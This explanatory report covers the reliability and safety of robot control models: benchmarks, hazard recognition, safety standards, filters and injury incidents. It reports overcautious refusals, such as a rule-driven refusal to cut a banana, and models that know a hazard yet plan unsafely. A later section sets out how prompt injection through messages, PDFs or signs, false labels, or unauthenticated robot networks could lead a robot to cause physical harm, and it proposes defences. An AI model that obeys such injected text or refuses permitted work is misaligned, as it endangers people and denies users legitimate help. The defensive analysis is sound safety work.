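| Connection blocked | First grasp on the moved object, out of 200 |
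|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Instruction to image features | 0 |
| Instruction directly to action | 64 |

The image route guides the arm to the object, while the direct route pulls it back toward the object's old position. With everything in its usual position, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route, which explains why the standard test never revealed the conflict. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised success on the object suite's position test from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. Success on standard LIBERO fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method did not help with barbecue sauce, because the model had no strong link between that name and the bottle.

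Memorised scenes therefore explain OpenVLA-OFT's failures quite well, but π0.5 has an ability that it doesn't usually show. π0.5 reached targets less often when they had moved farther. It reached every target that had moved by less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved by more than 30 cm. Even when the target had moved by less than 20 cm, it completed the task less than half the time.

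Singh and Kanjilal, of the company Ragento, changed the training data instead. They generated 132,610 recordings with the objects and furniture rearranged and trained a system with only 0.21 billion parameters. It averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests. When they shuffled the object positions it received, success on the object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it was relying on those positions and not replaying a fixed movement. The system also had a separate detector that listed every object's position, so the varied data may not fully explain the results. The company ran these tests itself, with a single training run. Still, the repair firm would be wise to record its demonstrations with bins and bearings in many different places.

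### One hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base on much longer tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks, each with 200 demonstrations that people recorded by teleoperation. The robot has 1.5 times the average human time to finish each task. Its score, Q, is the share of the task's goal conditions that it meets. A robot that meets four of five conditions scores 0.8, but only meeting all five counts as a full success.

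*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came ninth. In the team's own evaluation, it scored 0.446 and fully completed 27.3% of its attempts. The organisers retested only the top-ranked entries on private scenes, so they did not retest this one. The team won in 2025 with policies that scored 0.260 on 50 tasks. Its new policy scored 0.371 on the same tasks with less time allowed.

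The new policy, based on π0.5, scored 0.392 across all 100 tasks by itself. It scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight, including cooking bacon, on which the 2025 entry had scored 0.757. In seven of the ten bacon test scenes, the bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any demonstration. The lower shelf probably contributed to the zero, but the policy also failed in the other three scenes.

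#### Fourteen tasks for a language-model agent

The team gave 14 of the hardest tasks to an agent running on GPT-6 Astra. The agent scored 0.639 on them, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The submission contained only 106 of the agent's 140 attempts because time ran out. With all 140, the overall score would have been about 0.47.

The agent first practised each task in training scenes, where it could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, check which goal conditions it had met and start again. It also compared its movements with human demonstrations and wrote notes on what worked. The team never changed the model's weights. After practice, they froze the conversation and notes and started each test attempt from a fresh copy, without the save and reset tools.

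Larchenko and colleagues found that improving Astra's tools mattered more than the wording of its prompts. In the RoboDojo tests Astra had to judge distances from flat images, but here it could get the position of any pixel from a depth camera. An earlier version that estimated positions without depth data missed grasps by centimetres.

The comparison favours the agent because the team chose tasks on which the agent had done better in trials or the policy scored about zero. A typical attempt took the agent 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. The simulator paused while the model was processing, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue.

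### How failures unfold

A failed pick often starts with a small error. Suppose the gripper closes 5 mm off-centre, holding the bearing by its rim, and the bearing slips out on the way to the box. In nearly every recording the policy learned from, the arm carries a bearing to the box after closing its gripper, so the policy continues even though the gripper is now empty. It opens the gripper over the box and returns for the next part, leaving the box empty.

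The policy may not have learned how to recover, even if the camera shows the bearing on the floor. BEHAVIOR's demonstrations contain almost no recoveries, and Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts. Doing steps in the wrong order can also leave the robot in a situation that no operator recorded, such as standing in front of a closed fridge with both hands full.

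The team labelled the causes of failure on ten tasks in both years. Full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%, and failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 (an attempt that failed for two reasons counts as half a failure for each). Dexterity failures, mostly inaccurate picking and placing, stayed at about 30. The researchers suggest that robots that no longer fall over or skip a step get far enough to attempt the difficult grasps.

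Some ordering mistakes came from the recordings. Operators had often kept moving after they finished a task, and the 2025 policy learned from the extra frames and often stopped too early. The team removed those frames for 2026.

A simple rule can detect some missed grasps. An object between the fingers keeps the gripper from closing fully, so a fully closed gripper is probably empty. The team's software then reopens it, except at steps where operators closed it on purpose, such as to press a switch. The same check would work for a bearing, but it would not detect that the arm had picked up the wrong one.

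In small tests, training on recordings of recoveries raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60 and 75%. Human corrections raised the score on a coffee-making task from 0.267 to 0.367, but chance could explain the difference. The team could not collect such recordings efficiently for 100 tasks. The final policy nevertheless tried to recover more often than its predecessor, perhaps because it had learned from a wider range of tasks.

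Using a second model to monitor the robot has been less promising so far. The team had GPT-6.1 Sol watch the cameras and call in Astra when the policy got stuck, but could not attribute any gain to these interventions. After each one, control returned to a policy that still could not do the step that required precision.

### Tests on real robots

RoboDojo-RealEval, the physical counterpart of RoboDojo, gives each policy ten attempts at each of 18 tasks, spread over three types of two-armed robot. These were the leading results in August 2026, as *XPolicyLab* reports:

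| Policy | Average score, with credit for partial progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.9 | 12.8% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 12.0 | 7.2% |
| G0 | 9.0 | 4.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 7.9 | 3.9% |

π0.5's rate amounts to 23 successes in 180 attempts. It came first here but only fifth in the simulated version, with 6.9%, so a simulator is an unreliable guide to which policy will work best on a real arm.

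RoboArena, which began in 2025, spreads the work of testing robot policies among universities. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies on the same type of robot arm without knowing which is which, and records which did better. In the first round, evaluators at seven institutions compared seven policies in more than 600 paired tests. This method covers many more scenes than one laboratory could set up, but the repair firm cannot tell from a ranking whether even the best policy is good enough.

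Unfamiliar homes are another demanding test. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes, using two types of mobile robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The robots could do useful work, which was a notable result in 2025, but three homes are a very small sample.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the arm packs 300 bearings in a row without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

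(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so the firm can claim only that the arm's failure rate is below that.

A robot arm that makes 8,000 picks a day with a 1% failure rate fails 80 times a day. If each failure takes a worker two minutes to fix, that adds up to 2 hours and 40 minutes of work every day. To show that the arm fails no more than once a day on average, its operator would need 24,000 picks, or three full days, without a failure. If one pick failed during the test, the operator would need about 38,000 picks to support the same claim.

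Ten attempts, the number per task in RoboDojo-RealEval, prove much less. Even if all ten succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Three hundred picks of one type of bearing from one bin are weak evidence of how well the robot will pick tubes of grease. Similarly, a hundred attempts in each of three homes still sample only three homes. If the robot worked in all three, it could still fail in as many as 63% of homes. The firm also has to set the length of the test in advance, because if it restarts the count after every failure, it will eventually get 300 successful picks in a row by luck.

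### Robots at work

Robots in regular use can produce far larger samples than laboratory tests, but most of the published figures come from the robots' makers. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in over 1,250 hours. The company's targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift. At 99%, the robots would have misplaced 900 of the 90,000 parts.

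The same month, Agility Robotics announced that its humanoid robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers in a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The total shows sustained use, but not how many attempts failed or how often a worker stepped in.

Home robots have a weaker record, and people often control them in demonstrations. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's NEO in October 2025, a person operated it remotely for every task she saw. People also remotely assisted Tesla's Optimus robots as they interacted with guests at a company event in October 2024. Such demonstrations show what the hardware can do under human control, but they are no evidence that the robot's own policy could do the same.

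Remote help can also hide failures in a working warehouse. If an arm makes 400 picks an hour and a remote operator takes over once an hour, the staff on site may never notice a problem. At 8,000 picks a day, that would be 20 interventions a day, so the repair firm should ask suppliers to count remote interventions together with those on site.

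## Whether robots recognise danger

A robot can do exactly what it was told and still hurt someone. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give the example of a person who asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". If the robot fills the tub with water at 60°C, it completes the task and its collision sensors have nothing to detect, but the water scalds whoever gets in.

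Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and how people use them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a soft toy, which a robot must not put on a hot stove. Putting a saucepan there takes almost the same movement, so limits on force and distance cannot block one action and allow the other.

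Semantic safety takes three abilities, and a robot can have one without the others. It should refuse a dangerous instruction, such as when an employee tells the warehouse arm to put a can of spray lubricant on a heater. It should also notice a hazard the instruction doesn't mention, such as a can already lying on the heater when the employee asks only for a bearing. It then has to act safely, for example by putting the bearing down and calling someone.

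### Refusing a dangerous request

*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests whether simulated household agents refuse dangerous requests. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, it has 750 tasks covering ten kinds of hazard. Some requests are openly dangerous, some describe the danger only vaguely, and others hide a risky step in a long task. The most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the openly dangerous requests. A better language model improved the agents' planning but barely changed their awareness of danger. These agents date from 2024, so the exact refusal rate is weak evidence about current agents.

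Tests of VLAs also need to distinguish refusal from failure, because a robot arm that drops a knife while carrying it to a baby has not refused to hand it over. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each dangerous task with harmless ones that need the same movement, such as inserting an object into an ordinary slot instead of a power socket. It also records whether the robot reached the point at which harm was almost certain, even if it then failed to complete the task.

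Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs only on the harmless tasks. As the models got better at these, they also got better at the dangerous versions. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the critical point in 61%, so the completion rate alone understates how dangerous it was. On a real arm, with 100 attempts at each instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a child, π0 completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. The model almost never refused, and nothing in this training had taught it to.

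### Noticing a hazard nobody mentioned

Sermanet and colleagues built the first ASIMOV benchmark partly from injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. They used a language model to turn the reports into situations with safe and unsafe instructions. They also took ordinary pictures from cameras on robots and people, and used an image model to add hazards such as a chainsaw. People then voted on which instructions were undesirable. The answer often depends on the context, since a demolition robot may need to pick up a chainsaw but a robot clearing a dinner table does not. Answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo matched the human labels on about 90% of the injury questions.

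*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark ASIMOV-2.0, which adds generated videos and questions about a robot's own limits. Five people labelled each injury scenario and each video. The researchers discarded items on which the labellers disagreed too much, so the benchmark leaves out many of the ambiguous situations a robot would face.

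| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely in this written scenario? | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| How would this action change the risk? | 74% correct for the best models |
| How severe would the injury be after the action? | 66% correct for the best models |
| When was the last chance to prevent the injury in this video? | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
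| Which objects may this robot handle, given its limits? | Models broke the stated rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models did best at naming a danger already described in words. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were far less accurate at recognising risks in video, which is closer to what a robot gets from its cameras. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

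Even these questions prompt the model to look for danger. A robot fetching a bearing gets no such prompt.

### Acting safely afterwards

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) compared what nine language models recognise as unsafe with what they do. They first asked the models whether single actions were safe, then had them write complete plans for 243 household tasks. The average scene had 96 objects and 12 possible hazards, such as a metal spoon in the microwave or an expired potato. Written rules defined each hazard, and a simulator checked for hazards before every step and at the end. The models got an exact text description of each scene, so poor vision cannot explain their mistakes.

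Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe single actions. Its plans completed the task 93% of the time, but without extra guidance only 36% completed it safely. Qwen3-32B judged single actions most accurately, at 92.6%, but even with the most help, only about half of its plans avoided every hazard.

Some dangers appear only after the task is finished. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) describes an agent that cooks a meal as asked but leaves a fire hazard behind. When given the most help, Gemini 3 Pro avoided most hazards during the task, but in 62% of its remaining unsafe attempts, it left something in a dangerous state at the end.

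A model can also contradict itself within a single answer. Jindal and colleagues told a model that its gripper must not touch anything hot from friction and asked it to point to the items it could handle. In its written reasoning, the model identified a glowing, smoking section of climbing rope as the part to avoid, but it then pointed to that section.

As with a lost connection, stopping at once is not always safe. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a robot should not abandon a half-finished intervention if doing so would make the original danger worse. If the planner's confidence drops after the warehouse arm has lifted the can off the heater, the arm should not put the can back.

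Google's newer ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark covers some of these decisions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break the robot's limits, triggers a protective stop, withholds tasks that the VLA probably can't do, and asks a person when something is unclear. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this reasoning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work.

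### Why a model that knows the danger still acts unsafely

Part of the gap in CAPSafe between recognising hazards and avoiding them comes from the number of hazards. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions. If it avoided each of 12 hazards with that probability, and the errors were independent, it would avoid all 12 only 36% of the time (0.918¹²). 28% of its plans were free of hazards without help, and about half were with help, so accumulated errors could explain most of the drop from 91.8%.

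They cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro's result. The same calculation gives 91%, but without guidance only 37% of its plans were free of hazards. The questions about single actions named the action and included a safety reminder, whereas the basic planning prompt was a request for a plan that completed the task. Gemini 3 Pro could apparently recognise most of the hazards but did not look for them unless prompted.

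The model in the rope example misread the request. Its reasoning started from the assumption that the user wanted to see the objects that broke the rule, and its answer was correct for that reading.

For VLAs, the cause may be the training, which rewards a model for reproducing movements and never marks an instruction as one the robot should not follow. Chen and colleagues suspect that learning to move suppresses or bypasses what the original vision-language model had learned about danger. They note that a vision-language model used as a judge recognised every electrical and fire hazard in their tests. However, the judge was a separate, much larger model than π0, so this does not show that π0 ever had the same knowledge.

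### Rules, checks and training

#### Written rules

Sermanet and colleagues use the term "constitution" for a set of written rules for a robot. The software puts the rules at the start of the prompt, and the model checks each instruction against them. A language model can write the rules from pictures of dangerous scenes. It can also improve them by inventing a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amending the rule to cover it.

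The best constitution raised the model's agreement with people across the whole benchmark from 83.6% to 87.7%. When the prompt told the model to swap good and bad, the constitution raised agreement from 33.6% to 80.9%, so detailed rules helped most when the model's judgement was compromised. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of 87.7% and 80.9%. But the best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, which is slow for a robot to process and hard for a person to review. Some shorter ones lowered agreement without that prompt. One set of 32 rules reduced it to 79.1%, compared with 85.1% for Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws.

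Rules can also cause needless refusals. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items.

Farag and colleagues compared written guidelines with examples of safe plans. In the last row of the table, the model also reviewed and revised its plan before the simulator ran it:

| Help given | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
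|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 25.9% | 25.1% | 16.0% |
| Guidelines | 67.5% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 18.5% |
| Safe examples | 58.0% | 48.6% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Both | 76.1% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 37.0% |
| Both, plus self-review | 78.2% | 63.8% | 48.1% | 36.4% |

The figures are the share of tasks that the model completed safely. Guidelines improved Qwen2.5-72B's score only slightly, while examples improved it much more. Self-review made GPT-5 mini's plans safer, but its overall score fell because fewer plans completed the task. The guidelines summarised the same hazards as those in the test, so a firm that writes rules without knowing the hazards in advance would probably see smaller gains.

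#### A model that checks the robot

A separate model can review each action and hold the robot still if it detects danger. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-32B, which received the instruction and the camera image. It caught 83% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 14% of the harmless ones. It missed every task that would damage or lose belongings, such as throwing away a wallet, and wrongly stopped a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category.

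With a false-alarm rate of 14%, a checker that reviewed 8,000 harmless picks a day in a busy warehouse would stop the arm about 1,100 times, and staff would probably switch it off. The large models in CAPSafe had a similar problem when they judged single actions. Gemini 3 Pro missed almost no dangers but flagged 23% of safe actions as unsafe, while Qwen3-32B missed 8% of dangers and wrongly flagged 7% of safe actions.

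#### Training on dangerous situations

Chen and colleagues also trained the VLAs to refuse dangerous tasks. They generated recordings in which the arm starts towards the objects, stops before the critical point and returns to its resting position, and mixed these equally with recordings of harmless tasks. On the real arm, π0's completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its average success on harmless ones stayed about the same, at 47.4%. Success did fall on some harmless tasks. On the harmless version of handing something to a baby, for example, it fell from 89% to 83%, which may reflect needless refusals or just chance.

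This is by far the largest measured improvement, but it may be narrow. The refusals used for training came from the same kinds of scenario as the test, and the remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike. The model may have learned which words and objects go with refusal without learning why. Even a result of no dangerous completions in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

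Sermanet and colleagues released more than two million training instructions based on injury reports. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on only 200 pictures, each paired with a physical limit of the robot. The model learned to list every object, mark whether each one violated the limit, and only then answer. After training, it violated such limits less often than any of the leading models in the comparison, with no significant loss of accuracy in pointing at objects. The same process produced both the training pictures and the test, so the gain on a real robot could be smaller.

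### From misleading text to movement

Researchers have manipulated robots controlled by language models into taking harmful actions. If an agent can read outside text and operate a robot, prompt injection can cause physical harm as well as data leaks and false bookings.

Suppose the repair firm's agent also directs a mobile robot, and the haulage company's agent sends a message asking for the parcel to be left in the gangway by the fire door. The planner treats this as part of the delivery and calls the robot's tool with "put the parcel by the fire door". The VLA receives an ordinary instruction with no record of who wrote it. The motion software finds that the place is within reach, and the robot blocks an emergency exit. Every component works as designed, but none checks whether the sender had the right to decide where the robot puts things. A sentence in a supplier's PDF or a printed sign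 that the robot's camera picks up could have the same effect.

A checker that tests whether an action is dangerous would catch some of these requests, but it can be misled too. If someone has labelled a drum of solvent as water, both the planner and the checker may rely on the label and approve putting the drum near a heater. Sermanet and colleagues point out that rules cannot help when the model has no trustworthy information about the real scene. The checker therefore needs evidence that the attacker does not control, such as the firm's own record of the drum's contents. ASIMOV-2.0, HazardArena and CAPSafe all use accurate descriptions or pictures, so good scores on them are little evidence that a robot will resist deception.

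The firm can also prevent outside text from determining the action. The agent could take a collection time from the haulage company's message but choose the drop-off point only from a list that the warehouse manager has approved. The robot's own software should enforce that list, because the planner may be compromised.

An attacker who gets into the robot's network may be able to control the robot without fooling a model. ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, can encrypt messages and check who sent them, but these protections are off by default. Without them, another device on the network could send movement commands directly or replace the camera images. Sermanet and colleagues propose an independent safety module between the robot's body and everything that gives it orders, including remote operators. They have not built the full system, and the module would work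 only if commands could not bypass it and its camera images were genuine. The firm should therefore keep the robot on a separate network, turn on authentication and allow connections only from machines that need to control it.

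## Protecting people from moving machines

An employee at the repair firm reaches into bin 12 just as the robot arm starts moving toward it. The VLA's training data may include no examples of hands in bins, and the planner may still be using an old image. The firm needs protection that works even when both models are wrong.

Safety engineers start by listing a machine's hazards, such as a blow from the arm, fingers caught against a shelf or a bearing that flies out of the gripper. They remove what they can by design, for instance by fitting a weaker motor. For the remaining hazards, they add safeguards that keep people away from the machine, slow it down or stop it. Warning signs and training come last because they depend on people paying attention.

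The classic way to protect people from a robot arm is a fence with a switch on its gate. Opening the gate stops the arm through a separate circuit, whatever the task software commands, so a mistaken model or a prompt injection can't keep the arm moving.

### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

Engineers rate a safety function by how rarely it fails in a dangerous way. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate the rate for a gate switch from the known failure rates of its parts. They can't do this for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, because its billions of parameters have no such rates and nobody can list all the images it might receive.

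Testing alone would take far too long. The firm would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years with one arm, by the 3/n rule from the section on physical reliability. It would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

VLAs are hard to certify mainly because each new image is slightly different. Even a VLA that always produced the same movement from the same image would be almost as hard to certify. A report in Mint contrasts traditional robots, which follow fixed rules, with "probabilistic" humanoids, but randomness adds only a little to the difficulty.

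Engineers therefore leave the policy uncertified and add simpler checks that they can certify. The VLA may still miss the bearing, but other hardware and software limit how fast the arm moves, where it goes and how hard it pushes. The damage in the GPT-6 Astra trials showed that checking reach alone is not enough.

### Stops, distances and forces

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation. ISO (2025) revised it in February 2025. The standard distinguishes three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button. The safety system triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when a scanner detects someone. A normal stop ends ordinary work.

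An emergency stop is only a backup, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre before the person presses it.

The revision adds requirements for cybersecurity and divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a compliance firm, Class I is for robots too weak to be a significant hazard, and their safety controls are allowed to be less reliable. Nearly all other industrial robots belong to Class II.

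The new edition also includes most of an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless holding a foam block may be dangerous holding a blade. People can work close to a moving robot in three ways: they guide it by hand, the system keeps it at a safe distance, or the system limits the force of any contact.

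#### Keeping a safe distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person. The robot has to slow down or stop before the distance falls below

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time from detection to the start of braking, T_s is the braking time, and B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C is an allowance for an outstretched arm and for measurement errors.

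Suppose the employee walks at 1.6 metres per second, a usual assumption, and the arm can slow by 2 metres per second every second. The allowance C is 0.20 metres:

| Robot speed | Reaction time | Person moves | Robot moves | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.56 m | 0.11 m | 0.87 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.36 m | 0.36 m | 1.92 m |

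In all three cases, the person covers most of the distance. A faster robot needs more space partly because the person keeps walking while it brakes. The last row uses the longest delay from the earlier example of a VLA that starts a new chunk every half second. An arm that relied on the VLA to react to people would need more than twice as much space as one with a fast, separate sensor.

The method can make a busy warehouse unproductive, because an arm that stops whenever somebody comes within a metre may stand still for much of the day. It also protects only people the sensors can detect, so the firm has to place scanners where they will detect anyone stepping out from behind a rack before that person is within the protective distance.

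#### Limiting force

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. A simple model treats skin and muscle as a spring of stiffness k. When the arm hits a hand at speed v, the spring absorbs the energy of the collision, which gives a peak force of

F = v√(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_r + 1/m_h)

where m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the arm and the hand. With illustrative values of 10 kg for the arm, 0.6 kg for the hand and 75,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, a collision at 0.5 metres per second produces about 103 newtons.

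A hand against a shelf cannot move away when the arm hits it, as a free hand would, so μ rises to the arm's full 10 kg and the force to about 433 newtons. The arm would have to slow to 0.12 metres per second to bring the force back to 103 newtons. A heavy part in the gripper also increases the moving mass, and a sharp one concentrates the force on a small area.

### A filter on the robot's commands

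A protective stop interrupts the arm's work, even if a slightly slower movement would have been safe. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only when it would break a rule. If d is the distance to the nearest person and d_min the smallest distance allowed, the filter uses

h = d − d_min

and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α determines how quickly the robot may use up its spare distance. Since d_min is fixed, the rule limits the approach speed to α(d − d_min). With α = 1 per second, d = 1.2 metres and d_min = 0.5 metres, the limit is 0.7 metres per second. The filter would leave a VLA command of 0.4 metres per second unchanged but reduce a command of 0.9 to 0.7. When the robot can move in several directions, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the original.

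The permitted approach speed falls as the arm gets closer. If the arm always moves at that limit, the spare distance shrinks from 0.7 metres to 0.26 after one second and 0.09 after two, but never reaches zero.

The approach speed includes the person's own movement. If the employee walks towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second, the arm may move towards them at only 0.2. If the employee walks at 1.6, the arm has to retreat at 0.9. If a shelf blocks its retreat, the arm may have no permitted command left, so the firm still needs the protective stop.

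A larger α lets the arm work faster but requires it to brake harder. If the person stands still, the arm has to slow at a rate of up to α²h. With α = 1, this is 0.7 metres per second squared, well within the arm's limit of 2. With α = 3, it is 6.3, so the arm would come closer to the person than the minimum distance despite the filter.

#### When the measured distance is wrong

The filter's guarantee depends on an accurate value of d. If the sensor reads 1.2 metres when the employee is 0.9 metres away, the filter allows 0.7 metres per second instead of 0.4. If the sensor always reads 0.3 metres too far, the arm can come within 0.2 metres of the employee while the filter calculates a distance of 0.5 metres.

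If engineers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from every reading, although the arm will then usually slow down earlier than necessary. This does not help if the sensor misses the person completely, because the filter then does not limit the arm. Missing or contradictory sensor data should therefore trigger a stop. A camera system that finds people with a neural network also brings back the certification problem, so many installations use laser scanners that measure the distance to any object.

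### Robots that fall without power

Cutting the power stops the warehouse arm safely if its brakes hold the joints. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 10218 assumes a robot becomes safe when it becomes passive. But a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. If it is 1.8 metres tall and falls like a uniform rod, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), and a safety engineer told Mint that one could crush a person.

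A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a Category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and cuts it once the machine is at rest. The humanoid installation in *Toward Certified Functional Safety* keeps the power on while the robot comes to a standstill, and a lost connection triggers the same response. The sensors and logic outside the robot fit existing standards, but they pass the stop command to the robot's balance policy, and no machinery standard covers how a robot with legs should stop. Certifying the outside equipment would therefore not show that the robot stays on its feet.

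An emergency stop that works when a humanoid robot is standing still may fail when it is mid-stride with a heavy box. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares the problem with that of a self-driving car, which should pull over rather than switch off in traffic. Earlier research made humanoids better at recovering from a push, but it did not identify the states from which a given emergency manoeuvre ends safely. A monitor that estimates this could warn the robot's controller before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop safely. But if the monitor is itself a trained network, engineers face the same difficulty in certifying it.

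#### What manufacturers do

Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that after a fault its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling sideways. Dexmate, a Californian company, builds robots with a wheeled base instead of legs. The base contains the battery and electronics, which keeps the weight low.

Agility Robotics presented a new humanoid robot, Digit 5, in September 2026. The company claims, with a promotional video as support, that the robot monitors for people nearby and avoids them, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting reduces the height from which the robot can fall, but it takes time and depends on detecting the person early enough. The company's earlier robots at a car-parts factory work inside a plastic enclosure, which remains the better-proven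 solution.

#### The missing standard

The second part of ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hazards that arise when a robot moves around on a mobile platform, or any use where the public has access (ISO, 2025). Other standards have similar gaps, according to BSI, the British standards body. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial sites.

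ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. It approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The target is May 2028, and it was still mid-2028 according to reports in July 2026. The text is now a committee draft, so its requirements may change.

According to ISO, the draft covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels it has. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control, and all use outside industry. A remote-controlled humanoid that performs for children would be excluded for both reasons. The draft does not define "humanoid".

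### Injuries and near misses

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China, turned and kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen. According to a Hong Kong news report, 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026), a parent said that the boy was all right but that the staff had not reacted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and the cause as not established. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* describes the routine as scripted, which is plausible for a show, but the article is weak evidence for it.

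A more serious injury had happened in November 2025 but drew wide attention only in August 2026. A Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth. The robot was in a test rehearsal and staff misjudged the safe distance, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). The museum also admitted that the operator had made a mistake with the controls, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026). This suggests that a person was controlling the robot, but a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), attributes the injury to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". Counting such labels would overstate how often autonomous robots hurt people.

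| Place and date | Injury | Who or what controlled the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | Girl lost four teeth | Apparently an operator |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | Elderly spectator knocked over and bruised | Preset route, which the robot left |
| Public show, early 2026 | Man hit in the face, with bleeding | Disputed, possibly a learned policy |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | Boy kicked in the abdomen | Probably a script |

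In the third case, *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, describes a G1 that lost its balance and hit a man as it fell. But according to a social media post quoted in the report, the robot was already on the ground and kicked the man because its learned policy for getting up swung its legs. If the post is right, the policy did what its training rewarded and had no information about the man's face.

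Scripted and learned movement overlap more than the table suggests. For example, a person can choreograph a kick while a learned policy moves the joints and keeps the robot upright. None of these accounts suggests that a language model or VLA selected the movement.

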